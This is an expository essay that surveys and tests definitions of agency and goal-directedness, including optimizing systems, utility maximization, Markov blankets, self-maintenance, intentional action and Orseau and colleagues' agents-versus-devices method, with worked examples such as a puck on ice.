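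The comparison with a world that lacks the system can also make a definition too narrow, as Filan later noticed. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows from the debate about moral responsibility, where philosophers describe people who seem responsible for an act although they could not have done otherwise. For example, a night watchman might keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees by opening vents and lighting stoves, unaware that a colleague would immediately take over and do the job just as well if he fell asleep. The greenhouse would stay at 20 degrees without him, so the definition doesn't count him as optimizing its temperature, although he plainly is doing so.

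Filan thinks a better definition would look at a system's internal workings. For example, we can recognize gradient ascent, a standard procedure for maximizing a function, from its instructions alone, because each step improves the result a little. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no adequate definition of this kind.

### Robustness to disturbance

Filan's readers also discussed a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. An ordinary cap stays on the bottle as long as nobody unscrews it, but nobody could get this one off, so it achieves the same result in a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) builds on this idea by defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite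 disturbances along the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly changes the guess so as to reduce

(x² − 2)²

which is zero when x² = 2. At each step the program subtracts one thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. Now suppose that someone breaks in while the program is running and overwrites the guess with 3. The slope there is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin has an edge, however. If the intruder writes −3 instead, the program settles on minus the square root of two.

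A team of builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint is an optimizing system in the same way. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back in the morning. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because nothing returns it to its old orbit after a push. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify either, because moving one of them along the way changes where they come to rest.

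Flint applies the definition to the bottle cap by treating the bottle, cap and water as one system. The basin and the target set both contain every arrangement with the water inside, so the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle also has no tendency to return. A rock on a beach fails the definition for the same reason, since it stays in one piece but doesn't move toward anything.

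This verdict depends on choosing "inside the bottle" as the target. Suppose we choose "pooled at the bottom of the bottle" instead. If someone shakes the bottle, gravity makes the water run down the sides and collect again, with little help from the cap. The water moves to a small target set from a larger basin and recovers from disturbance, so the bottle of water is now an optimizing system.

Gravity also moves the ball in Flint's example of a ball in a valley, which the definition includes. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and it rolls back if we push it partway up the slope. Flint accepts including it because the definition allows for degrees. A barrier across the slope will stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The ball with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, so it is a more robust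 optimizing system, and there are many systems in between.

A tree is an optimizing system too. It grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, keeps growing if we cut off a branch, and may even sprout a new trunk if we cut it down. But nobody can divide the tree into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Even the DNA doesn't qualify as the optimizing part, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging one copy hardly affects the tree. Flint therefore treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class of optimizing systems, which includes a robot instructed to move a ball but excludes trees.

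Flint applies the same reasoning to the liver. A person trying to make money forms an optimizing system with the economy, because the person can get around many obstacles. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint thinks we shouldn't ask whether it is the part that optimizes, any more than we should ask whether the planet or the star is the part that orbits. This avoids calling the liver an optimizer of bank balances, but it leaves open where the agent is, and someone who needs to stop an unwanted process has to know which part to act on.

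Two of Flint's other measures might help to pick out agents, but a thermostat and its furnace also do well on both. *Duality* is the extent to which we can separate what does the optimizing from what it optimizes, and the thermostat and furnace are distinct from the room they heat. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would send the system toward a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory will make it carry the ball uphill, whereas no tiny change to a ball and a valley will do that. A slight turn of the thermostat's dial also gives the system a new target.

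Requiring robustness fixes the worst fault of the earlier definitions, because a system no longer qualifies merely by making a difference. But the definition is still too broad for agency. In a discussion of the essay, someone asked Flint about a galaxy with a large black hole at its center. Matter falls into the black hole from many different starting positions, and a small push rarely keeps it out for long. Flint agreed that the galaxy qualifies as an optimizing system, and concluded that he did not yet have a good definition of agency.

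The definition also needs a way to measure how small the target set is. The universe tends toward disorder from almost any starting point, but nearly every possible arrangement of matter is disordered. Flint classes the universe as at most an extremely weak optimizing system because its target set is almost as large as its basin. We also have to decide which disturbances count, since a robot that can cope with barriers and moved furniture may stop working if we change one bit of its code.

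### Maximizing a utility function

Economists describe a rational person as someone who maximizes a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. It is tempting to define an agent in the same way, as any system whose behavior maximizes some utility function. The trouble comes from the word "some". Let h be a complete history of what a system has observed and done, and define U as follows:

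U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system would have taken at that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

For any system, we can define a utility function U that gives 1 to histories in which the system behaves as it actually does, and no more than 1 to any other history. The system then maximizes U, because no other behavior could score higher. If lying still counts as an action, a stone maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it lies still.

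An even simpler recipe works without looking at the system. Let the reward R be zero for every action in every situation. Every course of action then earns a total of zero, so all of them are optimal. This causes a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that tries to infer a system's rewards from its behavior, because the zero reward fits any data perfectly. We can ban the zero reward, but the first recipe still works. Even if we also require the utility function to depend only on the present state of the world, the stone still counts as an agent, because we can assign a utility of 1 to every state in which it is at its current location.

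The point matters because of an argument about advanced AI. Suppose Ann would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a penny to swap the banana for an apple. A trader could offer her all three swaps and leave her with the apple she started with and three pennies fewer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if people's choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, which rule out circular preferences like Ann's, they choose as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Many writers on AI risk inferred that a superintelligent system, which no trader could exploit in this way, must look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. They worried about what it would do in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal.

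Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to inferring goals from consistency. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his objection to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. So a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that values twitching in exactly that way, and a trader can't take its money by offering it fruit. Shah also gives the example of a program that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A.

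The *Comment* calls this argument sound but says it overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) accepts the point about twitching but argues that consistency still pushes systems toward having goals. Others have pointed out that developers who score a system on the outcomes it reaches will tend to weed out systems that trade in circles. That is a good reason to expect AI systems with goals, and Shah also expects people to build them, but it depends on how people train AI and doesn't follow from the theorem. Maximizing some utility function fails as a definition of agency because everything would meet it.

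Looking at more behavior of the same kind doesn't show whether a system is pursuing a goal. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They make the same moves, so every utility function that fits one fits the other. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second plays terribly. Only the first seems to be trying to win, but we couldn't learn this from records of ordinary games.

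### Having a boundary

Perhaps we should look for agents before asking what they want. An agent has an inside and an outside, and what happens outside can affect the inside only through the boundary. Statisticians have an exact version of this idea, the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. To apply it to agents, we divide all the variables in a situation into four groups: internal variables I, external variables E, sensory variables S, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables A, through which the inside affects the outside. S and A together form a Markov blanket around I if

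P(I, E | S, A) = P(I | S, A) · P(E | S, A)

Once we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside, and vice versa. A bacterium's boundary is the membrane with its receptors and flagella. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* connects this idea with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents strongly expect to observe things that favor their survival and act to bring those observations about. For example, people drink to stay as hydrated as they expect to be.

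The equation has no term for survival or expectation, and it stays the same if we exchange I and E. So if the bacterium has a Markov blanket, everything outside the bacterium has one too, with the same membrane as its boundary and the labels "sensory" and "active" swapped. If an agent is whatever has a Markov blanket, then the rest of the universe is also an agent. We choose the bacterium because it is smaller, or because we already believe it is the agent.

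One rule of thumb on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, is to test a definition by asking whether it makes a black hole an agent. A black hole has a sharp boundary, the event horizon, and lasts for an extremely long time. When asked about this case, a defender of the boundary approach first argued that a rock is not an agent because it has no real inside, since a push on its surface moves the whole rock at once. This seems wrong about heat, since the middle of a large stone can stay cool long after the sun has warmed its surface. The defender then speculated that a black hole might be an agent that acts only internally. But an agent steers outcomes, and events inside a black hole have no known way of steering what happens outside.

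The definition becomes narrower if it requires the system to maintain its boundary against disruption, as a living cell does. Supporters of active inference add that a system can't do this for long unless it observes and learns about its surroundings. A skeptic offered the counterexample of a bacterium living in perfectly uniform surroundings. Sensors would waste energy there, so its descendants would probably lose them but go on repairing themselves and reproducing.

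Zarncke has used Markov blankets to search for agents in data. The method, called Unsupervised Agent Discovery, starts with a table of numbers recorded over time, without labels for what they measure. The program first discards variables that hardly change, then sorts the rest into a chosen number of clusters, grouping variables that share a lot of information. Then it tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket. Since no real boundary is perfect, the test allows a small amount of leftover information, ε, to pass between inside and outside. If the clusters fail, the program tries again with fewer. Finally, it labels each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and treats everything else as external.

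Zarncke tried the method on a simulation of simple machines in a shared environment. When the machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into a single agent. Zarncke thinks this makes sense, because a strict blanket requires independence, and machines that affect one another are not independent. This is still a serious limitation, since most of the agents we care about interact with other agents constantly. A larger ε would allow more interaction between agents, but it would also count clusters with hardly any boundary as agents.

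The program also merges things that never interact. If several solar panels stand far apart and respond to sunlight in exactly the same way, it puts them in one cluster, and the cluster passes the test as a single agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. We can infer the state of the other panels from the state of one, so statistically they belong together. But we wouldn't normally call even one solar panel an agent, let alone a scattered group, and the test for a blanket doesn't check whether the cluster is pursuing anything.

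Zarncke proposed inferring a cluster's goals afterward, using inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward that best explains what the cluster does. The zero reward explains all behavior equally well, so this step depends on a prior assumption about which rewards are plausible. Zarncke argued that simpler rewards are more likely in most environments. This step was not yet part of the program, and Zarncke did not claim that the method could find agents in real-world data.

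### Verdicts on the standard cases

The table's first column is the type of definition that Filan attacked, which requires only that some outcome be better than it would be without the system. The second is Flint's definition of an optimizing system, treated as if it were a definition of agency.

| Case | Better outcome than without it | Optimizing system | Maximizes some utility function | Has a Markov blanket |
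|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | Yes, on the side of a valley | Yes | Yes |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, with furnace and room | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, with its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Firm | Yes | Yes, with its staff and customers | Yes | Only if we allow a lot of leakage |
| Frozen game-playing program | Yes | Yes, with board and opponent | Yes | Yes |

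An adult walking to the shop for milk meets all four definitions of agency. The stone also meets them, which refutes all four. In the first definition we may choose the outcome, so the stone meets it by keeping a pile of papers from blowing away.

Only Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, and there are reasonable grounds for most of what it includes. A bacterium swims back toward food after a current has carried it off, and a firm that loses its sales manager hires another. The frozen program still plays toward a win if someone shifts one of its pawns, although losing its queen against a strong opponent may put it outside the basin of attraction.

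The Markov blanket definition is hard to apply to a firm because the firm's employees go home at night, read the news and talk to customers. A strict test would find no blanket around the firm, and a lenient one might treat the firm and its suppliers as a single system. The definition may therefore exclude firms that should count as agents, as well as include stones that shouldn't.

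## Which definitions shut out too much?

Stricter definitions can exclude the stone by requiring an agent to keep itself alive, act for reasons, contain a plan, or be good at what it does. Each requirement addresses a real worry about looser definitions, but each also excludes things we have good grounds for calling agents.

### Keeping oneself going

One family of definitions models agency on living organisms, and the main argument for it concerns error. If we define a system's goal as whatever state it tends to settle into, the system can never fail, because wherever it ends up is its goal. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the primary goal of every living thing would then be to die. They conclude that a goal needs a standard the system can fall short of, and that this standard has to come from the system itself.

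Organisms seem to supply a standard for whether their parts are working or failing. A heart that pumps too slowly is failing because the liver and lungs need blood at a certain rate, and the heart needs them in turn, so nobody has to assign the heart its job. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, among others, have built a general theory of living systems on this kind of mutual dependence.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can keep up a stable or recurring pattern, but López-Díaz and Gershenson also require that other processes in the system produce and maintain whatever makes things happen in it. A cell builds its enzymes and replaces them when they break down, whereas a thermostat's switch came from a factory, and nothing in the thermostat will replace it when it wears out.

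Barandiaran and Rama add three requirements for behavior. First, the goal must shape the behavior from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, although they do bend down to pick it up. Second, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. Third, success or failure must affect what it does next. A party guest who wants ginger ale and finds none in the fridge tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café, and goes back to the party once he has it. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever fails the third requirement. A robot that stops after finishing its task may also fail it, since it may have just reached its last instruction.

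These definitions count bacteria as agents but exclude nearly every machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, artificial systems lack even minimal agency. This exclusion could reflect a fact about machines or a choice about how to use the word "agency".

The exclusion of machines is partly a discovery about present machines, which depend on people for their repairs and goals. That could change. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the exclusion "an empirical and design claim", and they would accept a synthetic, nonliving system that regenerated itself and anticipated what it needed. They also criticize colleagues who treat agency as a basic feature of life without saying what evidence would count against that view.

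The claim that a system must maintain itself to be an agent rests on the argument that nothing else could give the system a standard of its own. No experiment on a chess program could establish that claim. Some organisms are difficult cases for the argument because they pursue goals that work against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker refuses food for a cause.

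Barandiaran and Rama can answer the case of the hunger striker. On their view, behavior sustains a web of habits as well as a body, and the web has its own conditions for survival. A habit grows stronger with use, as a river deepens its bed. The striker could therefore be maintaining an identity while harming the body. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against counting machines as agents. Barandiaran and Rama describe the web of habits as resting on a living body, yet nothing in the comparison with a riverbed requires one. A robot whose habits reinforced and depended on one another might have a standard of its own without metabolism. Requiring metabolism, at least, looks more like a stipulation, though a reasonable one for a biologist who wants to explain how living things differ from everything else.

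### Acting for a reason

Philosophers of action usually begin with people. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising my arm than the arm's going up. In 1963, Donald Davidson published what became the standard answer, that an action has a special kind of cause. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action, Davidson held that the haircut is Larry's reason because his desire for it and his belief that he could get it there caused him to go.

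The account allows for unintentional actions. If I flip a switch to light the room and thereby alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is something I do, because the same movement was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". But it isn't enough for the right desire and belief to cause a movement. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Many later versions therefore require an intention to keep guiding the movement while it happens.

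Davidson also held that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that having that concept requires language. It follows that a cat stalking a bird does not act intentionally. Since Davidson defined every action as intentional under some description, the cat apparently does not act at all. Few philosophers now accept this conclusion.

Harry Frankfurt's objection from 1978 uses a spider. A spider that scuttles across its web is doing something, but if you pick it up and move it across the web, something is happening to it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, from a university philosophy course, reconstructs the argument:

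1. There is a contrast in the lives of spiders between acting and merely being moved.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same.
3. Spiders have no intentions.
4. So intention does not explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention does not explain it in humans either (from 2 and 4).

Experiments on spiders cast some doubt on the third premise. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross describe experiments in which a *Portia* on top of a pole could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the lure, and choose between two paths it had never taken. Sometimes the right path first led directly away from the lure. The spiders chose correctly significantly more often than not. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* accepts that planning a route may fall short of having an intention, but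 concludes that we can't just assume spiders have no intentions.

The lecture then poses a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, the third premise is false. If some other inner state guides their legs, the second premise is in doubt, because the contrast in humans and the contrast in spiders would depend on different states and might only resemble each other. The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because a difference in mechanism doesn't show that "acting" means something different for spiders. A spring can drive one clock and a quartz crystal another, and both keep time.

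Frankfurt proposed that action is behavior under the guidance of an agent. This covers the spider, but it uses the word we are trying to define, and things other than agents can also guide behavior. The structure of the web guides the spider's steps, as a road guides a driver. Any theory of guidance should also explain an example from an essay at Minds Online, in which a macaque searching bushes for raspberries directs its attention from place to place until a bright object at the edge of its view captures its attention.

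Infants are another hard case for Davidson. In a well-known experiment by Jean Piaget, an adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and an infant of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More rounds at A make the error more likely. If the experimenters move the infant to the opposite side of the table before hiding the toy at B, the infant succeeds, because reaching to the same side as before now leads to B. Motor habit explains much of the reach, yet the infant still seems to be looking for the toy and failing to find it. Barandiaran and Rama argue that infants meet all three of their requirements. Anyone who denies agency to infants must also explain how creatures that cannot act develop into agents.

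Habitual actions are a problem for the standard account even in adults. Kent Bach argued in 1978 that people scratch an itch or duck under a flying object without intending to. Defenders of the account reply that intentions needn't be conscious, and that habits usually serve a larger intention. A driver changes gear without thinking, but is driving to work on purpose. This reply works better for the gear change than for ducking. Michael Bratman, who developed a theory of intentions as plans, found it unclear whether a general intention to protect oneself from flying objects could explain such cases.

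Ducking matters less than the spider, though, for sorting agents from non-agents. A person who ducks without an intention can still act intentionally at other times, so the standard account still counts that person as an agent. If spiders never have intentions, the account excludes them altogether. Its defenders can accept this and say that Davidson described only intentional agency, the most central kind, and that simpler kinds exist too. That seems right, but then the standard account is no longer an account of what all agents have in common.

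### Having the right structure inside

Other definitions specify what must happen inside a system, partly because behavior can mislead. The two tic-tac-toe programs, for example, made the same moves by different means. Kagan and colleagues add that inferring agency only from outward behavior is circular, because behavior then becomes the criterion for agency as well as the evidence for it.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require three abilities. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus. Getting exercise is worth 5 and getting wet costs 10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected value of walking is

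(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

and the person should take the bus if that has a higher expected value. Adlam and colleagues don't suppose that people do this arithmetic or always choose well. They require only the ability, so someone who walks to campus out of habit still qualifies. A thermostat does not, and nor does a cell. By contrast, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counts the thermostat as an agent of the simplest kind and puts systems that weigh outcomes near the top of its scale.

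Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent in a complex setting could not replace its model with a table of actions, because the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. A system that copes with new combinations must somehow encode that rain makes walking worse. They also cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model. If so, requiring a model excludes few highly capable systems. Most of those it excludes are simple, like the bacterium.

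Definitions that require a particular mechanism are more likely to shut out too much. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires planning over several steps, and rules out systems that only react or that keep no memory from one input to the next. This excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes a chess program that searches twenty moves ahead on every turn and then forgets everything. The board shows nearly all the program needs to know, so it plays about as well as one that remembers the game. It would make little use of a record of past moves, so it is hard to see why adding one should turn it into an agent.

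Requiring an explicitly represented goal has a similar weakness. Barandiaran and Rama say that goals needn't be encoded anywhere. They compare a goal to the shape of an elastic sheet under a rolling ball. The shape directs the ball, and the ball's weight changes the shape. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise argued that intelligent behavior doesn't always need a detailed inner model, and proposed robots whose layers of simple reactions connect sensing directly to movement. Defenders of representation have a good reply for cases like planning for the distant future, which is difficult to explain unless people represent that future, but their argument is less convincing for actions like crossing a room.

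Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, lists five elements and denies that a system is an agent if any of them is absent:

- *Perception* tells the system what the situation is.
- *Intent* is what the system is committed to.
- *Affective-conative inference* weighs what matters now, given those commitments.
- *Constraint* sets what the system may do.
- *Feedback* revises the other four in light of what happens.

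The requirements are this strict because ordinary feedback control explains how a system closes the gap to a target, but not how it decides which target matters. Dias Ferreira imagines a personal assistant program that receives a critical warning from the user's workplace, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The program could handle each one correctly and still fail by interrupting the user three times. If the family messages said a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first.

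On this definition a thermostat is not an agent. It senses the room, and we could generously call the set temperature its intent. But it has only one target, so it never weighs what matters, and it never revises the target or its switching rule based on the results of heating the room. The bacterium is harder to classify. Dias Ferreira requires each element only "at least in part", and a bacterium that meets food and a toxin together responds to the balance between them. It is less clear whether anything in a bacterium sets what it may do. The definition was made for assistants that act on someone's behalf, where permission matters a great deal, and it fits organisms less well.

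### Being good at it

A definition shuts out too much if it says that a system has a goal only when it does the best that anything could do to achieve it. Someone might add this requirement because, when we treat a system as having a goal, we often predict that it will reach the goal. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, tries to win even against a stronger opponent. But it would fail the requirement because its play is not optimal, since its successor AlphaZero would consistently beat it.

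The AI safety researcher adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, proposed to measure how far a system is trying to reach a goal, separately from how well it succeeds. The measure applies to a system S and a goal G, where G is a set of states of the world. It takes three steps:

1. Define a reward of 1 for every state in G and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including poor ones from the early stages of training. Call this set Pol(G).
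3. Measure the distance d between the system's own policy and this set, for example by counting the situations in which S acts differently from the nearest policy in the set.

The system's focus on the goal is then inversely proportional to the distance:

focus(S, G) ∝ 1 / d(S, Pol(G))

A weak Go player can score as high as a champion, because limited training toward winning also produces weak players. Someone who plays to make pretty patterns should score lower, because training toward winning rarely produces those moves.

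It is hard to decide how little training to allow. If none is required, any starting policy counts as a result of training, and every system is perfectly focused on every goal. adamShimi suggested requiring training to last until the program has updated its estimate for every state at least once. But one reader pointed out that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely strong, so competence would again become a requirement. Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every state would already know to avoid the fruit, so the measure would count a sensible experiment as a lack of focus. adamShimi agreed that the condition was unsatisfactory but had no replacement to offer.

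The measure also has trouble telling goals apart. Michele Campolo described a row of numbered states in which a system can always either move one step forward or return to the start. A system trained to reach state 500 and one trained to reach state 501 might act differently only at state 500, so if the row is long, each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Goals that are too easy are also a problem, because every policy is perfectly focused on the goal of being in some state or other. To address this, adamShimi would give less weight to goals that include many states.

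The repair cannot define agency by itself, as the stone shows. A stone can only lie there, so training it toward any goal would leave its policy unchanged, and its distance from the trained policy is always zero. This is no objection to adamShimi, who regards goal-directedness and agency as distinct. The basic point about AlphaGo also still holds. One of the readers had worked on a program that infers people's goals from failed attempts by assuming that they plan with limited time and imperfect judgment. The program separates how good a planner's judgment is from how much effort the planner spends, and a planner can have a goal even when both are low.

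### Too narrow for what?

Adlam and colleagues ask whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, and they don't insist that their notion of agency is the only one. To compare walking with taking the bus, an agent needs a copy of its world-model for each option, and a theorem of quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. They conclude that deliberation needs a good deal of non-quantum machinery. Their narrow definition suits this purpose because the theories they are arguing against concern human free will and consciousness. But their argument doesn't rule out a quantum system that steers toward an outcome without comparing options, so it doesn't support the same conclusion about agency in general.

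A definition of agency is too narrow for a given purpose if it excludes things that behave like the included ones in the respect that matters for that purpose. The same definition can therefore be right for one purpose and too narrow for another. Someone studying how life began cares whether a system rebuilds itself, so a definition that requires this rightly excludes a chess program. That definition is too narrow for someone playing against the program, who cares whether it will find another way to win when one is blocked. A frozen program often will, although it has never repaired any part of itself.

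### Verdicts on the standard cases

The last column takes the demand for optimal performance literally, before adamShimi's repair.

| Case | Maintains itself | Acts on intentions | Deliberates with a world-model | Has all five elements | Performs optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No | No | Yes, if lying still is a goal |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it never leaks |
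| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No, it overshoots |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Firm | Disputed | Only if groups can have intentions | Yes, if its managers' planning counts | Yes, if its staff's judgment counts | No |
| Frozen game-playing program | No | Disputed | Yes, if it searches ahead | Doubtful | No, if a stronger program exists |

An adult walking to the shop for milk meets the first four definitions but probably not the last, since few people take the best possible route. Requiring optimal performance therefore excludes a clear agent, and it can still count the bottle cap as one.

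Whether the firm counts as an agent under the self-maintenance definition depends on what we count as its parts. A firm creates its own posts, rules and contracts and fills a post when someone leaves, but it doesn't produce the people who fill them. The frozen program is a doubtful case under the five elements. Dias Ferreira counts a program as an agent if it learns by playing against itself, but freezing removes the feedback that revised its play, though the program still responds to each of its opponent's moves. None of the five definitions clearly includes both the bacterium and the frozen program, although both keep finding new ways to reach the same kind of result.

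## Can we call something an agent when goals predict its behaviour best?

A bacterium and a frozen chess program have almost nothing in common internally, but we can predict what either will do by asking what goal it is pursuing. Perhaps that is enough to make them agents. Dennett's intentional stance suggests so, provided that goals predict their behaviour better than the alternatives do. Without this condition, a lectern would also count as an agent, because "it wants to stay put" correctly predicts that it won't move. Two groups of researchers have turned this idea into a calculation.

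### Rules against goals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and gives outputs. We can describe it as a *device* by stating a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. We can also describe it as an *agent* by stating a goal and assuming that the system usually makes one of the best moves for reaching it. The model allows for mistakes by having the agent make a different move at random with some probability ε.

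An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal to try, so the method uses many of each. Every rule gets a starting weight, and the *device mixture* predicts with the weighted average of all the rules. The *goal mixture* does the same with goals. Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gave to the outputs the observer saw, and M_g the probability that the goal mixture gave to them. If the observer starts by thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

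P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Requiring a goal to predict behavior better than a blind guess rules out the zero reward. That reward makes every action optimal, so a model based on it gives every action the same probability. A utility function that rewards exactly what the system did is harder to rule out, since it predicts the behavior perfectly. The observer has to give it a very low weight because it takes about as long to state as the behavior itself.

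Orseau and colleagues first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, so the stone is a device. The thermostat is "on the knife edge", because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that can choose moves without searching ahead, is a strong candidate for being described as an agent. It only reacts to the position on the board, but describing its reactions fully would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

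In a computable version of the test, a triangle moved through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device rules could depend on the triangle's last move and what lay directly in front of it, which made 24 possible contexts. Four moves were available in each context, so there were 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules that always gave the same move in the same context. The goal mixture contained only four goals, one for each balloon.

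The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each mixture assigned to the triangle's moves, so lower is better. In the second row, the goal mixture's score is lower by nearly 7, which means odds of more than 900 to 1 in its favour.

| What the triangle did | Device mixture | Goal mixture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
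| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Switched to another balloon partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense, and the third row shows that a system can take a clumsy route and still count as an agent. Some verdicts depend on what Orseau and colleagues put into the mixtures. The triangle that switched balloons counted as an agent because they let the goal change partway through. With a fixed goal, the goal mixture scored 92.1, and the device mixture would have won. The triangle that turned at walls might have scored better as an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls".

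For the random walk in the last row, guessing evenly among the four moves would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The probability of 0.92 therefore means only that the device rules predicted the walk slightly less badly than the goals did, not that they explain it.

### A puck on the ice

The method can also give the wrong result for a clear non-agent. Suppose a puck slides ten squares in a straight line across smooth ice and hits a balloon. As with the triangle, we allow it four possible moves at each step, and going straight ahead is always the only best move toward that balloon. The other three balloons are behind it. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat all ten steps as a single context.

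The device mixture starts with no preference among the ways of dividing probability between the four moves. With A possible moves, the probability it gives to the same move T times in a row is

M_d = (A − 1)! · T! / (T + A − 1)! = 3! · 10! / 13! = 1/286

The goal mixture averages over every possible error rate ε. For a system that wants the balloon ahead, this gives a probability of 1/(T + 1), or 1/11, to ten best moves in a row. That goal has a weight of 1/4 and the other three add almost nothing, so

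M_g ≈ 1/4 · 1/11 = 1/44

P(agent | behavior) ≈ (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

Using the paper's own contexts makes the result worse. The last move then has its own context, because the balloon is directly ahead, so the device mixture can't use the earlier moves to predict it. The probability the mixture assigns to the whole slide drops to 1/880, and the puck counts as an agent with probability 0.95. A longer slide also favors the wrong answer. In the single-context version, the odds in favor of "agent" for a slide of T squares are (T + 2)(T + 3)/24, so they exceed 1 to 1 at three squares and reach about 21 to 1 at twenty.

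This is a false positive. The puck kept going because nothing stopped it, and if the balloon had been one square to the side, the puck would have slid past. A single slide can't reveal this, since the balloon never moved. The goals were also compared only with weak alternatives. Anyone who knows about ice would include the rule "keep going the same way", and if we give that rule a weight of one tenth, the probability that the puck is an agent falls below 0.2.

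So the verdict depends heavily on which rules the observer considers and how much weight each one gets. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version that includes every rule a computer could follow, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down. "Keep going" is very short, so it would get a high weight. But the rules also include a general planning program with a goal attached. Every agent is then also a device, though its rule needs extra bits to write out the planner, and goals can never beat rules by more than that fixed number of bits.

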